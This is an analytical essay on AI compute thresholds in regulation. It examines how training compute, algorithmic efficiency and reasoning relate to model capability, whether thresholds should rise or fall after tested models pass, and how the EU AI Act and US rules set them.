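Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the informal name for the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The OpenAI losses come from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). They can't be compared with Anthropic's because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this caution to Kaplan.

The scores come from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic tested Claude models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's models at the settings available to the public, which may favor Claude. For o3, GPT-4.5 and the three Claude models, AECI scores are within two points of those on Epoch's public index. The two indexes have since diverged, with Claude Fable 5 scoring 169.9 on the AECI and 162.5 on Epoch's index.

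o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, a gain that takes the frontier as a whole about a year and a half. GPT-4.5, which had better pretraining but lacked the new methods, had clearly lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. Pretraining therefore helped, but o3 still scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 despite weaker pretraining.

These comparisons hold loss constant rather than compute. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, and neither company has published how much it used for these models. If o3 started from a base model like GPT-4o, Epoch's estimates imply that it would have needed more than 6 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning to match GPT-4.5's total training compute. That is over one and a half times GPT-4o's estimated training compute.

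Better compute figures are available for DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which DeepSeek built on the same base model. V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Epoch puts R1 at 4 × 10^24. R1 used roughly a fifth more compute and scored 139.7 on the public ECI, compared with 133.1 for V3.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov looked for the same effect in 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss. Ivanov fitted a line predicting each model's ECI from its base model's loss and its release date. At equal loss, models scored 6.9 points higher for each year later they were released (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The open-weight frontier rose 13.3 points a year over the period, so about half of that rise didn't depend on better text prediction.

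Ivanov thinks the result may not carry over to closed models. Some of the 6.9 points may also come from distillation, since several open-weight developers have allegedly trained on Claude's outputs.

Companies didn't all benefit from reinforcement learning at the same time. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, while Anthropic's didn't speed up until late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning gave both companies the same boost, a year apart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain of nearly eight points in four months suggests that Anthropic was already getting some benefit before late 2025. Still, if the account is even roughly right, OpenAI had a large advantage for about a year that no comparison of training compute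 would have predicted.

Loss can also start falling much faster without a similar speed-up in capability. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. 机器之心 reports that the ECI did not speed up nearly as much.

### How fast training methods improve

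Pretraining itself also gets cheaper for a given result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates how quickly, using this equation:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is how much capability grows with compute, and b is the quality of everything else about the training, such as methods and data. To estimate k, the paper uses Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, because the models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average is 0.168. Among frontier models, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of:

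e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate depends heavily on k. Using only Llama 2 gives a fourfold improvement a year, using only Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. The paper describes the Llama 3.1 result as suspect but keeps it for lack of a strong reason to exclude it.

Earlier work found slower progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) analyzed hundreds of published models and estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.8-fold a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to rebuild that total from individual inventions but could account for only a 3,360-fold gain.

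Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one public training recipe and one public data set from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models with combinations of them. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes improved it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the combined improvement is 44-fold over six years.

| Source | Period | Measured by | Gain per year |
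|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | Text prediction | 2.8× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Text prediction | 2.1× |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Ten fairly easy benchmarks | about 1.9× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Frontier models to 2025 | Many benchmarks combined | about 6× |

The estimates measure somewhat different things. The first three concern pretraining, and Patel and Han worked at a tiny fraction of frontier scale. The sixfold figure covers any improvement that training compute doesn't explain, which can include gains from reinforcement learning.

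Even a short lead in methods matters at that pace. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer whose methods are six months out of date needs about 2.4 times as much compute to match a rival. That factor is as large as the whole estimated spread in compute among Hashim's four models. If efficiency only doubles each year, the same developer needs 1.4 times as much.

Data may be the most durable of these advantages. Companies publish few details of their training data, and although a competitor can measure a finished model's speed or test scores, it can't recover those details by inspecting the model.

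### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues argue that the most important efficiency gains vary with model size, whereas all these annual rates are based on a single multiplier for small and large models.

They first removed newer features, one at a time, from a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Most of the features gave less than a twofold gain. Their effects also overlapped. All the changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the main type of language model before the Transformer arrived in 2017, compared with the 21.7-fold expected from multiplying their separate effects.

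Next they trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew as the models improved, from 7.9-fold at one level of loss to 29-fold at a lower one. The reason is that loss fell faster with compute for the Transformer. Leaving out the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, the two curves look like this:

LSTM loss = A × C^(−p)

Transformer loss = B × C^(−q), with q larger than p

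Setting the two losses equal gives the compute each design needs for the same result. The compute factor is the LSTM's requirement divided by the Transformer's, and it grows in proportion to C^(1 − p/q), where C is the LSTM's compute. If q is a quarter larger than p, the factor grows as C^0.2, so a hundredfold increase in compute makes the Transformer's advantage 2.5 times as large. If p and q were equal, the advantage would be the same at every scale.

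Extending their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues divide the total gain as follows:

- replacing the LSTM with the Transformer: 352-fold
- a better balance between model size and data: 3.7-fold
- everything else they counted: 2.6-fold

The second item corrects advice from a 2020 paper by Kaplan and others. That advice led developers to build models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Like the first item, the correction matters more at larger scales. Together the two account for 88% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. At about 10^16 FLOP, the gain from all the improvements could be as low as twentyfold.

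This is why large developers benefit more. A university that trained small models throughout the period saw modest progress, while a company whose budget grew every year saw gains in the thousands from the same published inventions. Measured progress also depends on the model used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers. Under that assumption, as developers scale these models up, their efficiency rises 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays constant relative to ordinary Transformers.

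The same point is a problem for the simplest notion of effective compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) criticizes the usual formula, in which capability is algorithmic quality multiplied by training compute, and offers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only if a developer has enough compute to exploit them. Two companies with the same methods could then have different compute factors over a third company only because they work at different scales.

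*Algorithmic progress in language models* looked for this effect and found it negligible. But it used published models, where newer methods tend to appear alongside larger budgets, so its statistical analysis would have had trouble separating the two. Gundlach and colleagues could vary methods and budgets independently, but they had to extrapolate a long way because their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters. Their LSTMs may also have underperformed, since few researchers still know how to get the best out of them. Raising or lowering the gap between the two exponents by a quarter changes the totals, but the two large items still make up most of the gain.

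The gain from mixture-of-experts designs may also depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a twentyfold gain at 10^20. The gain grew with scale in both. Their estimates differ widely, but neither study supports a constant factor of two. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates such a pattern with made-up gains of 1.1-fold at 10^20 FLOP and fourfold at 10^25.

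When leading companies train at the same scale, a scale-dependent method creates a large capability gap if only one of them has it, and the gap widens as their training runs grow. The method creates no gap if they all know it. A small-scale test might not show that the method is worth having.

Reinforcement learning may work the same way, but nobody has measured its efficiency across a wide range of compute, and Gundlach and colleagues left it out of their study. Forethought thinks it probably does work the same way, because a model has to succeed some of the time before a developer can reward its successes, and because small models level off early.

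### Letting a model work for longer

Inference compute can change what a model achieves after training has finished. Processing or generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of the cost of training on one. For a model like DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion parameters on each token, a 64,000-token chain of reasoning takes:

2 × (37 × 10^9) × 64,000 ≈ 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP

That is about a billionth of what Epoch estimates R1 took to train. A user with one hard problem could spend a thousand times as many tokens on it without coming anywhere near the training total. (The rule leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text, so very long chains cost more than this.)

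The simplest way to use a larger budget is to try again. If a model solves a problem on 10% of attempts, the attempts are independent and the user can recognize a correct answer, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − 0.9^n

This gives 41% for five attempts and 88% for twenty. Real attempts often fail for the same reason, so the actual gain is usually smaller. Repeated attempts help much less when a user can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Hacking attempts are easy to check, since the attacker either gets in or doesn't.

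Reasoning models use their extra tokens on one long attempt instead. Reinforcement learning trains them to do this, so the effect of training is hard to separate from the effect of the extra tokens. Both contribute to the rise from GPT-4o to o3, which uses many more tokens per answer.

Capability scores therefore depend on the reasoning budget that testers allow. On the scale used in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Claude Opus 4 scored 2.26 with 16,000 tokens for thinking, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2.22 with 64,000. Epoch's rough estimates give Opus 4 more than four times the training compute, which should have put it about 0.25 ahead by the paper's equation, rather than 0.04. The smaller thinking budget may explain some of the shortfall, but so could an error in the compute estimate for Opus 4, which is speculative.

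Two models with equal training compute and equal public scores can thus differ in the hands of someone willing to pay for more tokens.

### Compute or better methods?

Mertens and colleagues at MIT credited compute with 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capability. They looked at different things:

| | Mertens and colleagues | Kaplan |
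|---|---|---|
| Period | October 2022 to March 2025 | Recent years, up to December 2026 |
| Models | 809, mostly open-weight | Mainly Anthropic's |
| Capability measure | MMLU-Pro | AECI |
| Reasoning models | Left out of the main analysis | Included |
| Compute figures | Calculated or estimated from outside | Anthropic's own, mostly unpublished |
| Result | Shares for individual models | No percentage |

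The period matters because compute per training run was growing quickly during most of the years the MIT data cover. Anthropic's compute per run then grew more slowly, and most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. Even an important factor that barely changes can't explain much of a change in capability.

The two also divide up different quantities. The MIT percentages apply to a model's whole score, measured from a baseline of about 10^18 FLOP, while Kaplan was describing growth from one frontier model to the next. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* provides figures for estimating how growth up to late 2025 splits between methods and compute. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year on the paper's scale, and better methods would have added 0.297 of that with compute held constant. That attributes 54% of the growth to methods and the rest to compute, with a wide margin of error.

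A similar calculation is possible for Anthropic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so one unit is worth about 24 points and tripling compute adds:

0.168 × ln(3) × 24 ≈ 4.4 points

Claude Opus 4.7 scores 14 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the public ECI. Epoch estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and Nesov thinks Opus 4.7 probably took less than 10^26. By these estimates, compute at most tripled, which would account for less than a third of the rise. But Epoch's range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet goes down to 1.1 × 10^25, in which case compute could have grown ninefold and would account for more than 60%. These figures favor Kaplan's view but don't establish it.

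When an algorithm's advantage grows with scale, how much of the gain is attributed to the algorithm and how much to compute depends partly on the method of accounting. The Transformer's 352-fold advantage in 2023 required both a new design and a large budget. The MIT regression uses one slope for compute across all periods, so it counts much of any advantage that grows with scale as an effect of compute. A company looking back at its own inventions would naturally attribute the advantage to them. Neil Thompson is an author of both the MIT study and the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, which suggests that growing budgets may explain most of what others have measured as algorithmic progress.

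Given these differences, little of the conflict is about the past. Models trained with vastly more compute scored better on knowledge tests through early 2025, which is consistent with Kaplan's position. But the MIT result can't be extended to reasoning models, and the loss figures for GPT-4o, o1 and o3 show why.

The main disagreement is about what the next advance will require. If the MIT slope still holds, staying at the frontier will take ever larger training runs. Kaplan thinks runs below 10^26 FLOP might be enough. IT之家 reports a milder claim from McCandlish, that a large part of recent gains came from better algorithms and not only from more compute.

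Anthropic's record so far isn't enough to choose between them, because its biggest jump came with Mythos and Fable, whose training may well have exceeded that amount. Anthropic has already published loss and capability scores for these models. If it also published their training compute, readers could see how much of the jump came from a larger run.

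## How a threshold raised after each wave would work

A regulator would have to set thresholds without knowing whether the next advance will need a larger training run. Hashim's proposal leaves most details open, but it amounts to a procedure with four steps:

1. Set the threshold above the training compute of the last wave and below the amount expected for the next.
2. Have developers test every model that crosses it for dangerous capabilities.
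3. If the tests find nothing dangerous, raise the threshold.
4. If they find something, keep the threshold where it is and give the developers of those models further duties.

Hashim leaves step 4 implicit, writing only that restrictions should depend on test results. Each step makes assumptions about how models cluster, how good the tests are and how fast things happen:

| Step | Clustering | Tests | Timing |
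|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Set | Waves have a gap in compute between them | None | The regulator can predict the next wave's compute |
| 2. Test | The most dangerous models are among those with the most compute | Tests bring out everything a model can do | Results arrive before the model is in wide use |
| 3. Raise | No rival gets much more from the same compute | A pass leaves a known safety margin | Methods improve little before the next round |
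| 4. Keep | Dangerous models will go on needing that much compute | Tests show which models are dangerous | Duties take effect before followers catch up |

The tests have to allow for later improvements to a model. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can be equivalent to using 5 to 20 times as much training compute, and they suggest a roughly tenfold safety buffer for future improvements. Epoch attributes a roughly tenfold compute saving to reasoning techniques, which alone could have used up that buffer.

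A rising threshold also creates a timing problem. In their advice to the European Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*) suggest that developers notify the regulator when they commit the compute, typically three to four weeks before training begins. But a training run takes two to six months, and until it ends there is no finished model to test. If the regulator reviews the threshold every six months, it could change between when a developer plans a run and when the run ends. Erben and colleagues therefore want regulators to publish projected thresholds in advance.

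### Trying the procedure on recent models

Suppose a regulator had adopted Hashim's proposal in October 2024 and set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, about five times GPT-4's compute. By Epoch's estimates, Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and probably Claude Opus 4 would have crossed it in the first half of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost certainly would not have. OpenAI's o3, which scored eight ECI points higher than Grok 3, would have been exempt from testing if its reinforcement learning used less than about 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

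Suppose the tests found nothing and the regulator raised the threshold to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, just above Grok 3. Most of the Claude models of 2026 would have been exempt, because they used at most a fifth of that compute. Mythos, the model Anthropic restricted, might also have been exempt. Nesov first estimated 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for its family and later 3 × 10^26, which fall on either side of the threshold. The regulator would have had Anthropic's own figure, but outsiders can't tell whether the procedure would have covered Mythos, the most important case.

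### A worked example

Say a regulator tests models trained with 10^26 FLOP, all of them pass, and a year later the threshold stands at 3 × 10^26. Over that year, training methods become six times as efficient, the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. A developer can now train a model just under the threshold without testing it. Measured against the methods of the year before, its effective compute is:

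3 × 10^26 × 6 = 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP

That is 18 times the effective compute of anything the regulator tested. The higher threshold accounts for a factor of three and better methods for a factor of six, so keeping the old threshold would have reduced the gap to a factor of six.

By the paper's equation, converted to ECI points as before, the untested model would be ahead by roughly:

0.168 × ln(18) × 24 ≈ 12 points

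The frontier has recently taken about ten months to rise that far.

### The threshold that holds tested capability constant

The regulator could instead choose the threshold so that exempt models stay within a fixed distance of tested ones. Let C be the compute of the tested model and G the gain in efficiency since its developer trained it. Let M be the safety margin, meaning how many times the tested effective compute the regulator is willing to leave untested. A model just under a threshold T has an effective compute of T × G, which must not exceed C × M. Dividing by G gives:

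T = C × M / G

With no margin (M = 1) and a sixfold efficiency gain, the threshold has to fall from 10^26 to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP within a year. The threshold can exceed the tested compute only while the margin is larger than the efficiency gain. With the same sixfold gain, a threshold of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would need a margin of 18.

How fast it has to fall depends on a number that nobody knows well. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The table starts from a test at 10^26 FLOP and adds a slower rate, twofold, which is close to what some studies of pretraining found:

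| Efficiency gain per year | Threshold after a year, no margin | Threshold after a year, tenfold margin | Time until a tenfold margin is used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 40 months |
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 25 months |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 15 months |
| 60× | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 7 months |

With a tenfold margin, raising the threshold to 3 × 10^26 after a year is safe at the two slower rates but not at the two faster ones.

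A new round of tests resets G to one, because the newly tested models use current methods. The threshold can rise if their training compute has grown, but it should fall if their compute has shrunk, even when every model passes. For example, a regulator who had tested GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which was trained with less compute, and found both harmless would still not know what GPT-5's methods could produce with GPT-4.5's compute.

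Developers also differ in efficiency at any one time. A regulator that had tested only Grok 3 would have needed to set G at about 13 on the day of the test to allow for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That gives a threshold of roughly 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with no margin. So the regulator has to know how efficient the best developer is, even if it has never tested that developer's models.

Regulators have reasons to lower the threshold more slowly than the formula implies. If efficiency gains depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, a small training run benefits less than a large one. Heim and Koessler write that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast the threshold needs to fall, since society may become better at defending itself against a given capability. Measuring G directly would help, but Erben and colleagues call experiments at frontier scale prohibitively expensive and ask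 whether regulators could fund smaller, targeted ones.

A threshold that keeps falling eventually becomes impractical. *The Closing Window* warns that developers could at some point train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor, and that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to train one.

### The case for raising it anyway

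A wide enough safety margin removes the problem for a while. If a regulator had good reason to think that models would become dangerous only after a hundredfold increase in effective compute, the 18-fold jump in the worked example would still leave a margin of more than fivefold. In 2024, it was reasonable to assume a wide margin for some risks. Hashim wrote that chatbots at the time gave would-be makers of biological weapons little more help than a Google search would.

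But a test doesn't measure how much more training compute, in FLOP, it would take to make a model dangerous. A regulator would have to extrapolate that from the model's scores, which is unreliable because some abilities appear suddenly, as arithmetic did in GPT-3. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview suggests that models are already close to the danger point in hacking.

Another argument for raising the threshold is that it is meant to give early warning. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a threshold that rises over time so that it affects only a few companies, each training a frontier model once or twice a year. Erben and colleagues similarly recommend using compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of capability. They would rely mainly on other rules as older capabilities spread to cheaper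 models, and would lower the threshold only as a last resort, because a lower one would cover many old and harmless models.

Early warning can be useful even if the danger later spreads. CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) estimated that better methods and cheaper hardware cut the cost of training a model with a given capability about a thousandfold in five years, so a model that costs $70 million to train today could be matched for about $70,000. But it also projected that developers cut off from better chips would take two or three years to match a frontier model, which would give governments some time to prepare. On this view, a rising threshold makes sense, provided nobody takes an exemption as evidence that a model is safe.

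### How many models a fixed threshold would cover

The most common argument for raising thresholds is that a fixed one will cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would be covered by dividing up the world's AI compute. They assumed that this compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year and that developers would use 40% of it to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% for later releases. They also assumed that each year's largest model would use between 5% and 50% of the training compute, and they divided the total among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest used about 90% of all training compute.

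Running this simulation 1,000 times gave the following totals, with medians first and 90% intervals in brackets:

| Threshold | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

In the median forecast, 48 new models would cross 10^25 FLOP during 2028, compared with 22 during 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) started instead from investment in the largest training run. It projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030.

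These forecasts count only models notable enough for Epoch's database, which makes them too low for thresholds far below the frontier. Epoch also counts each training run once, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 count as one model. A regulator who included every modified version could count many more. But some of the models are available only in China, where a Western regulator's rules wouldn't apply.

Kumar and Manning's model reproduced the counts for 2020 to 2023 within its 90% intervals, but this is a weak test because they fitted the model to data from those years. Later counts are a better test. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has 33 models over 10^25 FLOP, close to the median forecast, which works out at 34 for that date if the count grew steadily through the year. Epoch couldn't rule out another 22.

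Epoch's list stops there, so only a partial check is possible for 2026. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months. That fits the median forecast of 32 new ones during the year.

The forecasts for larger runs look too high, at least on public information. Published estimates put four models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2025 (Grok 3, GPT-4.5, Grok 4 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4), which is within the forecast range. The total would have to triple in 2026 to reach even the low end of that year's range, and most Claude models stayed below 10^26 FLOP that year. Grok 4 was still the largest run known to Epoch AI a year after its release. The usual fivefold annual growth would have taken the record to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Developers may have trained larger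 models without disclosing it.

If this continues, a fixed threshold of 10^26 will cover fewer models than expected, which weakens the case for raising it. The threshold may also miss more of the important models. The argument that a threshold should rise because it covers too many models is stronger at 10^25, where Erben and colleagues recommended a tenfold increase. Even there, raising the threshold isn't the only remedy. Kumar and Manning point out that governments could also hire more staff and lighten the duties for less risky models.

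### Thresholds tied to the largest training run

A frontier-connected threshold moves automatically, because its definition is a distance from the largest training run so far. In Kumar and Manning's version, the regulator looks up the largest existing model every three months. For the next three months, the rules cover any new model that is larger than that one or within a set distance below it. They measure the distance in orders of magnitude and consider three values. The thresholds below assume that Grok 4 is the largest run, while the counts are their forecasts, which allowed for larger runs by 2026:

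| Distance in orders of magnitude | Share of the largest run | Threshold in FLOP | New models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1/3 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 7 (2–16) |
| 1 | 1/10 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 15 (6–29) |
| 1.5 | about 1/32 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 22 (11–46) |

The median forecasts stay at 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028 for a distance of one order of magnitude. A regulator could plan its staffing around that number, although the intervals are wide.

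Such a rule benefits efficient developers. Before Grok 3, the largest run in Epoch's estimates was Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold one order of magnitude lower would have been 5 × 10^24. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an estimated 3.4 × 10^25, would have been well above it. After Grok 3, the threshold would have risen to 4.6 × 10^25, and Anthropic could have trained the same model again without testing it because xAI had used more compute. DeepSeek-R1, which scored slightly higher than Grok 3 with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would have been exempt at all three distances if DeepSeek had released it a few months later.

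Followers gain even more from the rule over time. Suppose the largest model, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, turns out to be dangerous, and the threshold is a tenth of that. If efficiency improves sixfold a year and the largest run grows fivefold, the compute needed to copy the model falls while the threshold rises. The two meet when:

30^t = 10, so t ≈ 0.68 years

After about eight months, only a month more than the average Chinese lag, a follower could match the dangerous model without crossing the threshold. After two years, the follower would need 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP and the threshold would be 90 times higher. If the largest training run stopped growing, the follower would have to wait about 15 months to match the model without crossing the threshold.

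The rule does exempt followers who pose no new danger. It would not cover a company that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 to build something like GPT-4, whereas a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would.

Erben and colleagues see other drawbacks. Developers can't be sure which rules will apply to a model they are planning, and a leading company could influence the threshold through what it discloses. By announcing one huge run, it could exempt its own smaller models along with its rivals'. Secrecy about training compute would also make the threshold uncertain. Because estimates of xAI's largest run differ tenfold, a threshold set one order of magnitude below that run could fall anywhere between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

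Erben and colleagues suggest basing the threshold on the overall trend in frontier compute, which would make it depend less on any single run. A ranking would do the same, such as the one in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, which treats a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Neither approach accounts for efficiency. Erben and colleagues lean toward a permanent expert body that continuously reviews the threshold, which would give developers less certainty but let the regulator respond to new methods.

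### Is compute good enough as a first filter?

Some critics object to both fixed and moving compute thresholds. In an essay quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Hooker calls the relationship between compute and risk highly uncertain and rapidly changing, and describes fixed thresholds as "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer based on Hooker's work, notes that some small models outperform much larger ones, as Llama 3 8B does Falcon 180B. Cohere develops language models, and Hooker led a research group there at the time.

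The example shows that model size is a poor guide to capability, but it overstates how poor a guide compute is. The 6 × N × D rule multiplies parameters by training tokens, and Meta trained the small Llama model on about 15 trillion tokens. Cohere's primer recommends replacing static thresholds with dynamic ones rather than rejecting thresholds altogether.

Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that a compute threshold gives developers one more reason to cut compute, a cost they already want to reduce. Banking rules that depend on a bank's size, by contrast, use a measure that companies generally want to increase. If regulators raise the threshold with the frontier, Ball argues, it will cover only the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller ones soon reach the same capability with less compute. But if they keep it at 10^26, he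 expects it to eventually cover much of the industry.

Erben and colleagues observe that developers have tended to use efficiency gains to train larger models rather than to cut costs. That was true of the industry until about 2025. Since then, GPT-5 and most of the 2026 Claude models have fitted Ball's account better, though Ball's prediction that the 10^26 threshold would cover much of the industry has not yet come true.

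Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that thresholds worked because pretraining was expensive, predictable and confined to a few companies. If progress comes from reasoning and other techniques instead, more companies can take part, and regulators can no longer predict a model's capabilities from its scale. Caputo recommends that they also track data, inference compute and new algorithms, and require more openness from developers. Caputo took seriously the reports that pretraining was running out of data, but OpenAI's rapid improvement in pretraining loss since GPT-5.3 suggests that any limit was temporary. The argument doesn't depend on a limit, because the gains from reasoning were real either way.

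Heim and Koessler reply that critics such as Hooker misjudge what a compute threshold is for. They argue that it is an initial filter, which should mainly trigger notification, testing and risk assessment, and that developers should be able to drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. Regulators in other fields also use crude filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, checks whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration before it starts a full risk assessment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats thresholds as a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure.

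This answers the complaint that a threshold burdens harmless models, because a large but harmless model can pass its tests and go on sale. It does little about the opposite error, in which a dangerous model falls below the threshold and never reaches the better tests. Raising the threshold after each wave makes this more likely. Heim and Koessler write that efficiency gains are a reason both to lower the threshold, to catch the same capabilities, and to raise it, to spare the growing number of small developers who can reach it.

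Erben, Heim and colleagues later described two developments that could defeat a rising threshold. Developers might keep improving the same pretrained model with little extra compute, or efficiency might grow faster than training compute. In 2025 they saw no sign that developers were doing the first, and they assumed that compute was still growing faster than efficiency. OpenAI's progress from GPT-4o to o3 at almost the same pretraining loss looks like an example of the first, unless its reinforcement learning used a very large amount of compute. The sixfold estimate for efficiency growth is already higher than the four- to fivefold growth they assumed for compute, though the difference is well within the efficiency estimate's margin of error.

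They also suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. They propose this mainly to catch developers who underreport compute, but it could also find efficient models. DeepSeek-V2, which had the largest error in Epoch's test of imputation, would have stood out. But a regulator would need test scores for models below the threshold to check them this way, and compute would then no longer be the first filter.

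## How existing laws set and update compute thresholds

The European Union and the American states with frontier AI laws have not adopted Hashim's procedure. Their laws set a fixed compute threshold. Where the laws provide for updates, officials are supposed to consider changes in technology, but no law makes an increase depend on whether the last group of models passed its tests. None of these thresholds has changed so far. By late 2026, the main proposals in the United States would have cut the threshold to a tenth of its current level, whereas Hashim argues for raising it.

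### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act has special rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model falls in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

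The developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Because the definition refers to the most advanced models, the developer can support this argument by comparing its model with them. The Commission can reject the argument. It can also designate a model below the threshold, using seven criteria that include the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, therefore describes the European threshold as sufficient but not necessary.

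These exceptions let the law partly follow the frontier even if the compute threshold stays the same. A company that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 to build something like GPT-4 would have a good case for exemption, since the best models now score about 40 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The Commission could also designate an efficient model like DeepSeek-R1, which was well below the threshold. But it has to decide case by case, and it can designate an efficient model only after noticing it.

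The European Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. It first consults experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object and can extend that to six.

The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including changes such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The threshold could move either way, since larger training runs are a reason to raise it and better algorithms are a reason to lower it. In 2025, Erben and colleagues advised the Commission to raise it tenfold. It was still 10^25 in April 2026, according to Bertuzzi.

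### Two American attempts

Biden's Executive Order 14110 would have been the easiest to update. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. These numbers applied only until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical definition, which the order told it to update "as needed on a regular basis". The department could therefore have changed the thresholds for each new generation of models without a vote in Congress. But a later president can revoke an executive order, and Trump revoked this one in January 2025, before the department had put its own definition into force.

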